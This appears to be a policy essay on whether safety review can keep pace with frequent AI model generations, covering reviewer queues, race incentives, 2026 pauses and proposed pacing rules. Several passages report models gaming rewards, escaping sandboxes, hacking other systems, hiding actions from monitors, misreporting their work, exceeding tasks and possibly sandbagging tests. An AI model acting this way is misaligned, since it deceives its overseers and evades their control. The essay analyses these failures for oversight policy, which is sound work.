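When the load is above 1, unfinished work carries over from each generation to the next. For example, a developer with a seven-week interval and 20 reviewers has about half the reviewers it needs. Its 20 reviewers work on one generation at a time and need 13.75 weeks to finish each one.

| Generation | Training ends (week) | Verdict (week) | Weeks waited | Newer generations by then |
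|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 27.5 | 20.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | 55 | 34 | 4 |
| 8 | 49 | 110 | 61 | 8 |

With 20 reviewers, each generation waits 6.75 weeks longer for review than the one before. A load only slightly above 1 is much less dangerous. With 39 reviewers, the shortfall would be two person-weeks per generation, which a little overtime could cover.

A load just below 1 can still cause long waits, because some reviews run long. In the simplest textbook queue, where work arrives and finishes at irregular times, the average wait before a review starts is load ÷ (1 − load) times the average review length. That is four review lengths at a load of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. Generations arrive more regularly than work does in this model, so the real waits would be shorter, but they would still rise steeply as the load approached 1.

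Software projects already have backlogs of this kind. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on code review, describes OpenClaw, a project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting, and notes that many such changes eventually become too outdated to merge. Its author thinks such a system can keep working only if its owners slow the inflow or drop some of the work. Pi, another project, automatically closes proposed changes unless its maintainers trust the contributor. A maintainer loses little by closing an outdated change, but an AI developer loses more by dropping the review of an outdated model, because that model has been writing code and preparing data for its successors.

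Reviewers under pressure may also avoid a visible backlog by spending less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that have to review AI-written submissions, explains why nobody may notice. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 changes, of which 1% contain a fault, and catch 80% of the faults. They find eight and miss two. Then the volume doubles, they have half as long for each change, and they catch only 40% of the faults. They still find eight, but now they miss 12. Anyone who tracks only the number of faults found would conclude that nothing had changed.

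The drop in review quality when examiners have less time is well documented at patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### The ways out

The table shows how many reviewers one developer with a seven-week interval needs under each option. "More staff" assumes, as above, that ten people can answer a question in six weeks.

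| Way out | Reviewers needed | Verdict before the next generation? |
|---|---|---|
| None (overlapping reviews) | 39 | No |
| More staff on each question | 100 | Yes |
| Three questions instead of ten | 12 | No |
| Review of every second generation | 20 | No |
| Review of every fourth generation | 10 | No |
| A 26-week interval | 11 | Yes |

Hiring more reviewers costs money and takes scarce experts away from other work, and it gains less time than one might expect if the load keeps growing. Naito proves that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year eventually overtakes a workforce that grows by a fixed number of people. When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays this by only 2.6 years. If the load doubles every year, because generations come faster and each takes longer to review, doubling the staff delays it by one year. At that rate, a developer that has 22 reviewers,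 needs 11, and hires another 22 every year will need all 88 of its reviewers after three years and will fall behind from then on.

Slowing the growth of the load works better. Cutting growth from 100% a year to 50% makes the remaining time 1.7 times as long, and a load that stops growing never overtakes the staff. Naito's proof assumes that anyone may submit work for review, as at a patent office. That isn't true inside a company that decides how many models to train. Outside evaluators are more like a patent office, since five developers can each send them models without considering what the others send.

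Cutting the review from ten questions to three reduces the reviewers needed from 39 to 12, but misses any problem that only the other seven questions would have revealed. A developer can also keep the full scope and use software to select what people read. Business Today reports that Anthropic's online monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions its agents made in August, or about one in 47,000. Spending five minutes on each blocked decision would have taken about ten full-time reviewers. A separate system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts, and from these about 50 high-priority cases a week reach a person.

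People then see only the transcripts the software flags. To learn what it misses, they would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, which works well for finding common faults but takes very long for ruling out rare ones. If 300 of these transcripts contain no misbehaviour, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Reading them takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. For a rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 transcripts, the same number as in an alignment audit. Reading those would take 10,000 hours, nearly all the review time available for a generation in the example.

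A company could review only every nth generation. Anthropic's risk reports already work somewhat like this. They come out every three to six months, so at a seven-week interval each would have to cover between two and four generations. This greatly reduces the review work, but the unreviewed models are put to use too. If a company reviews every fourth generation and a flaw first appears in the generation after a reviewed one, the next review starts 21 weeks later and takes 11 weeks. Reviewers would catch a flaw that persists from model to model about seven months after it appeared, and would probably never see one that appeared in only a single unreviewed generation.

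It also matters which generations are reviewed. With a fixed schedule, a developer under pressure can put its riskiest changes into a generation that nobody will check. Choosing generations at random prevents this but might skip the largest jump of the year. Reviewing the models that improve most would catch the jumps, provided the tests that measure improvement haven't saturated.

The periodic company-wide assessments that METR prefers skip generations too. METR says in its June progress report that the breadth of its spring assessment let it reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without the company's permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, yet it planned only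 tentatively to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Anthropic alone released six main models between the spring assessment and mid-November.

A company that runs several reviews at once gets a verdict on every generation, but always late, and it has to support all of the review teams. METR's assessment relied on the two Anthropic researchers who, in METR's view, knew most about its subject. At a two-week interval, about 55 assessments would be under way at any time, and at two specialists each, they would occupy 110 of the developer's staff. Those 110 people can't all be the ones who know most about the subject, and many of those who come close are probably building the next model.

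Reviewers can start before training ends, so part of the review overlaps with the training run instead of with other reviews. The six METR employees inside Anthropic are well placed to do this, and they don't need approval to publish, which removes one source of delay at the end. If they could do four of the 11 weeks' work on partly trained versions, the verdict would arrive seven weeks after training finished. But a model can change a lot late in training, especially during reinforcement learning, and reviewers would have to repeat any test whose result might have changed.

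Lengthening the interval between generations to 26 weeks lets 11 reviewers answer all ten questions before the next generation arrives. It also slows progress, including on medicine or security, and weakens the company's position against rivals that don't slow down. If the company uses the extra weeks to prepare a much bigger improvement, it loses part of the benefit for review, because a bigger improvement takes more checking.

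### The shortest interval a workforce can support

Turning the two conditions round gives the fastest pace at which a given group of reviewers can still deliver every verdict on time:

shortest interval = the larger of (developers × person-weeks per generation ÷ reviewers) and (review latency)

In the example, one developer's 25 reviewers can support an 11-week interval. Both sides of the formula equal 11 weeks, so a 26th reviewer wouldn't shorten the interval unless the reviews became faster. Anthropic's main releases from June to November came 38 days apart on average, about half that interval.

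A more realistic case is five developers sharing 100 full-time reviewers, since METR and the UK's AI Security Institute together have somewhat more than 100 technical staff, many of whom do other work. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Limit from load (weeks) | Limit from latency (weeks) | Shortest interval (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 20 questions instead of 10 | 27.5 | 11 | 27.5 |
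| 5 questions instead of 10 | 6.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Only 60 of the 100 reviewers are free | 22.9 | 11 | 22.9 |
| 200 reviewers | 6.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Three developers instead of five | 8.3 | 11 | 11 |
| Latency of 5.5 weeks | 13.8 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Latency of 16 weeks | 13.8 | 16 | 16 |

Doubling the number of reviewers shortens the interval by less than three weeks, and halving the latency doesn't shorten it at all. Doing both brings it down to 6.9 weeks. AI tools that save reviewers' hours would help in the same limited way unless they also cut the time spent waiting for data, interviews and approval. Adding questions can lengthen the interval without limit, since doubling their number doubles it.

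The supportable interval also lengthens over time if more capable models take more work to check. If the person-weeks of review per generation rose by half each year, the same 100 reviewers would need 20.6 weeks between generations after one year and almost 31 after two. Review would then fall behind next year even if the developer kept to the pace its reviewers can support this year.

The table's most important assumption, which it does not state, is that a generation takes 275 person-weeks to review however much it improves on the last. Some checks do take the same amount of work for any model, but others, such as writing harder tasks or investigating new behaviour, take more work when the improvement is larger. If the work at a seven-week interval is split evenly between the two kinds, and models keep improving at the same rate when the interval lengthens, one developer would need 25 reviewers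 at 26 weeks instead of 11. If all of the work grew in proportion to the improvement, five developers would need 196 reviewers at any interval, and 100 reviewers could keep up only if the models improved more slowly.

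## Why developers shorten or skip review, and when they have paused

A developer that can't keep up with its reviews can slow down or check less. If it slows down, it loses time to its rivals, while if it misses a flaw, other people bear part of the harm. Each developer therefore has a reason to check less, even if all of them would be better off checking fully.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a new model and must choose between a full review and a short one. The market is worth 10 points, which they split evenly if they make the same choice. If only one shortens its review, it reaches customers first and takes 8 points. A short review also makes a serious accident more likely, which would bring lost trust and emergency restrictions for both companies. Each developer therefore loses 2 points for every short review, including the other's. The numbers are invented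 to show the structure of the incentives.

| | B reviews fully | B shortens its review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews fully | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A shortens its review | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both developers would rather review fully and get 5 points each than shorten their reviews and get 1 point each. But if B reviews fully, A gets 6 points by shortening its review and 5 by reviewing fully. If B shortens its review, A gets 1 point by shortening too and 0 by reviewing fully. A therefore does better by shortening whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both shorten and get 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, because A may want every developer to review fully and still shorten its own review.

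### What changes the result

Developers play this game again with every generation. Suppose each reviews fully until the other cuts a review, then shortens every review after that. A developer that cuts gains 1 point once and then loses 4 points in every later round. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, reviewing fully is worth 5 ÷ (1 − *p*) and cutting is worth 6 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Cutting is worth more only if *p* is below 20%, meaning the game will probably end after the current round.

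A company that expects one generation to give it a lasting lead places a higher value on being the only one to cut review. If cutting alone were worth 20 points instead of 6, *p* would have to exceed 79% for full review to be the better choice. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion can therefore weaken cooperation before any explosion happens, because executives believe them.

The calculation also assumes that B notices straight away. If B needs four rounds to find out, A collects the higher payoff four times, and *p* must exceed 67%. Companies can see when a rival releases a model but not how thoroughly the rival checked it first. Even serious failures can stay hidden for months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, only after a Wall Street Journal inquiry, that its Gemini model had hacked into three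 companies in May.

Liability changes the payoffs more directly. Suppose a developer that shortens its review must compensate the other for the 2 points of harm. Cutting alone is then worth 4 points instead of 6, which is less than the 5 from reviewing fully. If B cuts, A gets 2 points by reviewing fully and 1 by cutting too, so full review is the better choice whatever the other developer does. Liability is weaker in practice, because a court would have to trace the harm to a skipped check, and the worst accidents could cost more than a company can pay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei argues that a company that follows future AI rules should still be liable for damage it causes through lack of care.

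Companies might also be rewarded for being careful. In the table, any reward worth more than 1 point makes full review the better choice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's method for creating such a reward. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the method but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this. The method also works only for practices that recruits can see, such as published policies, and few applicants will know whether a test ran for three days or three weeks.

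### Pressures specific to AI

Keeping a new AI model from researchers during review delays the next model, because they could be using the new one to help build it. A drug company that waits for approval earns its money later, but the drug wouldn't have helped to invent the next one. If a new model lets researchers work 1.3 times as fast as the old one did, they lose 1.2 weeks of progress at the old pace during a four-week review. The company loses this progress even if it has no rivals. The loss comes mostly from delaying internal use, and outsiders can't see when that use began or what checks came before it.

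Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic's stock offering on November 19 raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its prospectus had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

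Investors don't always react badly to a delay, though. On the morning Anthropic's postponed pretraining run made headlines, the company's shares rose about 7%. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, but also points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise proves little.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors' demand for fast releases. The payoff table suggests another reason, which is that a longer wait does a company less harm if its rivals have to wait too.

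### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check its latest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It released o3 a few days later.

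Automation can make a test faster to run without making it worse, but it helps much less with problems that people discover only by working with a model for weeks. Short tests also continued in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra after Apollo Research had tested it for only about three days, too short a time to be conclusive. OpenAI had far more evidence of its own, but it didn't wait for a longer outside test.

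Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

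A clause like this could discourage rivals from lowering their standards, because they know OpenAI can do the same and take away the advantage. But it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Much depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its own conditions, and OpenAI decides that itself.

Anthropic moved in a similar direction in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy has a public "roadmap" of safety goals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing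 these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but calls them "no hard commitments".

Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards. The table leads to the same conclusion, since a developer that reviews fully while its rival cuts review gets nothing. The weakness of the new policy is that it allows Anthropic to continue when competitive pressure is greatest. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted this rule, none would pause.

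### Reviews that fell behind inside the companies

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each environment consists of a task for the model, the software it runs in, and the grader that scores it. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faulty environments began to appear faster than they were repaired. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Some runs had also trained on the model's chain of thought by accident, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

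To find out how much flawed training environments matter, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment), attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Training one model on 80 bad environments exaggerates the effect of a few slipping through, but the results suggest that skipping a check during training can matter as much as skipping one before release.

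OpenAI's checks on internal work also had gaps. Before July it monitored its internal coding agents and its largest reinforcement-learning runs, but not every training run or other use of a model that involved tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported in July that earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but that its long-running model, which staff used before release, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

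### The pauses of 2026

Developers have also slowed down, at some cost. These are the main cases.

| When | What the developer held back | Trigger | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training | Training from an earlier saved version |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Faulty environments outpaced review | About a month | Environments that passed a new review |
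| July–August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Smaller runs, then the largest run on August 28 |
| July–August | Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Three break-ins during evaluations | Several weeks | The evaluations and most environments |
| August | OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Almost four weeks from the announcement | Release from September 3, with limits on cyber use |
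| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |
| September 20 | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | A model got round an internet block | 11 days | Training and internal use on October 1 |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No new date reported | No release reported |
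| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model | No incident, but a wish for stronger security and alignment | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

Most of these pauses were partial. Right after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its researchers' models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each type of work separately before allowing it again. Some work on Astra was still waiting on August 18 because it didn't yet meet the new security rules, while safety research had priority for moving to the new systems. On September 1, OpenAI had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

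OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone.

The September pause went further. OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models after a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents attack its sandboxes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training without internet access. It also built a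 control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of case because OpenAI gave up a planned product. The model didn't always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Jain also said the bar is particularly high for models that reach users. That leaves open whether OpenAI's own researchers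 could keep using Astra, and internal use matters most for how quickly the next generation is built.

The table omits Anthropic's longest hold because Anthropic never called it a pause. In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Staff had access to the model for part of that time, so Anthropic lost sales and publicity but not all of the research benefit.

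Anthropic also reassigned staff as part of the November delay. It had transferred dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and related teams to safety and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. It had also repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the delay but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release, though Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier. The delay therefore affected the model after next more than the models Anthropic was selling.

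Meta's case is the hardest to assess. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the delay of a Muse model while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. On August 5, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, which it blamed on a misconfiguration. It is unclear whether that incident caused the delay.

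### Planned reviews or reactions to incidents

Three of the nine pauses followed incidents in which models had broken out of their limits. Four more resulted from the developers' own checks. Anthropic saw signs of cheating during training in February and a growing backlog in April, and OpenAI's tests raised concerns about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's November delay had no specific trigger, and the trigger for Meta's pause is unclear.

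Checks before release were the most effective review points. OpenAI had written its "Critical" threshold before Astra existed, tested the model against it, and strengthened its safeguards before releasing it. It also stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests that it presumably runs on every model. These decisions show that a company can give up a release date when its own results are bad, which the simple payoff table doesn't predict. An obviously misbehaving product would hurt its maker's reputation, so the table probably understates how much a developer loses by shortening review when customers will see the result.

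OpenAI's two broad pauses in training both came after a model had reached systems it shouldn't have. Anthropic's July pause had the same kind of cause. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation, which covered 141,000 evaluation runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Its routine checks had missed them, though they should have caught the problem about three months earlier. Anthropic had been monitoring its agents and some risky evaluations as they ran, but for most evaluations it had only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

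The April freeze fell between a planned review and a reaction, because Anthropic had not scheduled it but acted on a backlog before any public incident. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated each one only after repairs. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set criteria for each team's return, which most teams had met by early summer. This is the clearest example of a company slowing down because its review load was above 1. The freeze came too late to keep the faulty environments out of earlier training, and Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents.

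Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, OpenAI's 11-day pause could be long enough if the company fixed the problem. But the fastest METR review in 2026 took four weeks, so a similar outside review could not have finished before OpenAI restarted. OpenAI itself judged that its fixes were good enough. When METR and Redwood reported on the weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, they said they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

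Outsiders also learned about several pauses too late to respond to them. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed the April freeze on August 31. In a repeated game, a company gains little by pausing secretly, because rivals can't match a pause they don't know about. A public pause gives them the chance to match it, although the two companies' pauses in July and August probably overlapped because both had incidents, rather than because one was following the other.

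Anthropic announced its November delay before it ended, but nobody outside the company can check the original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus, filed on October 26, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company alone decides what counts as satisfactory, so if it starts pretraining on time, it will be hard to tell whether it was satisfied or had just stopped waiting.

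## What a limit on the pace would measure

In 2026 each developer decided for itself when its pause could end. A rule that applied to all of them would need a quantity that outsiders could check, such as days, chips or a test score. Developers would adapt to whatever the rule measured, so each possible quantity has its own loopholes. Some limits would tighten automatically when reviewers fell behind, while others would stay fixed until someone changed them.

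### Calls for pacing

Much of the talk about "pacing" AI goes back to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier developers published in July 2026. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It contains no threshold or date, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. This vagueness probably helped it collect signatures, because people who want to cap computing power and people who only want better audits could both sign.

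In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei defined pacing more precisely. Companies would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

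The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country build AIs above a certain capability level. A company could meet this definition without meeting Amodei's by training its models slowly and checking none of them, or meet Amodei's without meeting this one by checking every model thoroughly but moving as fast as ever.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and proposes an "if-then" version. Experts would set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to society's defences, or to spreading the AI it already has. Under this proposal, research could still go much faster than it does today.

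The table compares six quantities that a rule could limit.

| Quantity | Who would set the number | Does it adjust to review capacity? | Simple way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between generations | Legislators or an agency | Only if someone resets it | Make each generation a larger step |
| Capability gain per year | An agency with its own tests | Only if someone resets it | Do badly on the tests on purpose |
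| Computing power for training | Legislators or an agency | No | Train more efficiently |
| Computing power for experiments | Legislators or an agency | No | Relabel the experiments |
| Share of research done by AI | An agency | Partly, since less AI work leaves less to check | Have people approve AI's work unread |
| Completed review of the last generation | Reviewers, through the time they take | Yes | Call the next model an update |

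### A minimum time between generations

An inspector could check whether a company had kept to a minimum interval between model generations using little more than the dates in its training records. Legislators could set the interval at 26 weeks, for example, which would leave room for an 11-week outside review. But if the work of checking a generation grew by half each year, 26 weeks would soon be too short, and someone would have to notice and change the law.

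A developer could also use the extra time to make each generation a bigger step, or avoid ever finishing a new one. A company that updated a single model every day, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, might never have a new generation to count.

A limit on releases would be easier to check, because releases are public. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. The US government has already affected releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. But a model that customers can't use can still help build its successor, so a limit on releases would slow sales more than the feedback loop.

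None of the main proposals of 2026 sets a simple minimum interval between model generations. The closest ones restrict what a company may do with a new model once it exists.

### Waiting periods for AI research

In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

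Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates what the 14 days would buy. If it takes six more generations for AI to escape human control, the waits add up to 84 days, which he thinks is hopelessly little. He makes the generous assumption that no progress happens during each wait. In practice, the company's researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter:

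delay = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up here is how much faster researchers work with the new model than with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take 14 ÷ speed-up days with the new one, and the delay is the difference between the two. The table assumes that each wait ends before the next generation arrives.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model is 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 times | 2 times |
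|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 21 days | 45 days |

At a speed-up of 1.3, six waits of 14 days would delay Häggström's six generations by about 19 days in total, and six waits of 90 days would delay them by about four months. A waiting period therefore causes little delay when each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and the delay grows as the feedback loop gets stronger.

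The wait also gives people time to find problems before a model starts work on its successor. Amodei argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Fourteen days is enough for a short test like Apollo Research's three days with Astra, but METR's fastest review of 2026 took four weeks. Sixty days would cover that review, and 90 would also cover METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. If the agency lengthened the wait whenever reviews ran late, the limit would depend on review capacity, but Amodei leaves that to the agency's discretion.

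A developer could get round the rule by improving its models in small steps. If "significantly greater capabilities" meant a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a company could train three models in a row, each four points better than the one before, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had been through a wait, not with the one just before it.

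The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer version, in which companies could use an AI for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. At Anthropic's recent average of one main release every 38 days, its researchers would be working with a model about seven releases old. The public would normally get each model before the company's own researchers used it to build new ones, which would reverse the current order. Reviewers would also gain nine months of evidence from public use, the kind of evidence METR relied on when it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

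The group likes this rule partly because people who doubt that AI can speed up its own development should expect companies to lose very little by using an older model. But auditors would have to check what each AI system was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to get around.

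### The share of research done by AI

A rule could instead limit the share of research that AI does. Such a limit would require figures like Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. An agency could cap the share at 25%, for example, and lower the cap when reviewers couldn't keep up, which would leave them less AI work to check.

This share is hard to measure, because each company could define "leads" differently and have its own models do the rating, as Anthropic did. A limit would also encourage companies to disguise AI-led work by having researchers approve it without reading it, which would weaken review. If an AI system designs an experiment and a researcher approves it in ten seconds, the company could report the experiment as human-led.

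Instead of a single percentage, the Institute for Progress wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write guidelines that include risk thresholds for automated research, required levels of human oversight while it runs, and plans for moving staff and chips elsewhere. The institute doesn't think current automation justifies using such a plan. It sees the main value in government and industry working out in advance what they would do the day after a sudden jump in capabilities.

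### Capability gain

A rule about capability would more directly measure what people worry about than a rule about days or chips. For example, it could allow each developer to gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the public frontier. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments learn to measure capabilities with a single metric of this kind, preferably one that includes some private tests that companies can't train for.

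Developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A company could stay within the limit all year and then finish a model that exceeded it. Because the training can't be undone, the rule would have to restrict what the company did with the model next. A cap on the annual gain also doesn't limit the number of models. Ten small steps might add up to the same gain as two large ones, but reviewers would have to run the checks that any new model needs ten times instead of twice.

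Companies could also train a model to do badly on the measured tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. A company that directed its effort towards skills the index doesn't cover would be harder to detect, because it wouldn't have to hide anything.

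Amodei would use capability to trigger checks instead of limiting capability itself. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints where a developer whose model had reached a defined level would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei developed this in his November essay into a proposal to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities. This ties the limit to the developer's safety work, but it depends on someone having time to judge the evidence.

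### Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold

Anthropic's policy already sets a threshold for the speed of progress, reached when AI lets the company make two years' worth of progress in one year. Once Anthropic crosses it, the policy requires stronger protection against theft and fuller monitoring of the company's AI development, but it doesn't require the company to slow down.

It is hard to tell when Anthropic has crossed the threshold, partly because the same pace can be a doubling compared with one period but not another. The 2025 version of the policy used the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, measured in effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35 is 1,225). METR instead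 compared Anthropic's recent benchmark gains with those from March 2024 to October 2025, part of an unusually slow period for the company.

Measurement errors also matter more over short periods. At 14 ECI points a year, the score rises 3.5 points in a normal quarter and seven in a quarter at double speed. The difference between those quarters is about as large as the change in GPT-4's score between two versions of the index, which was almost four points. Over a full year, the gap between 14 and 28 points would be much clearer, but by then Anthropic would have made nine or ten more main releases at its recent pace.

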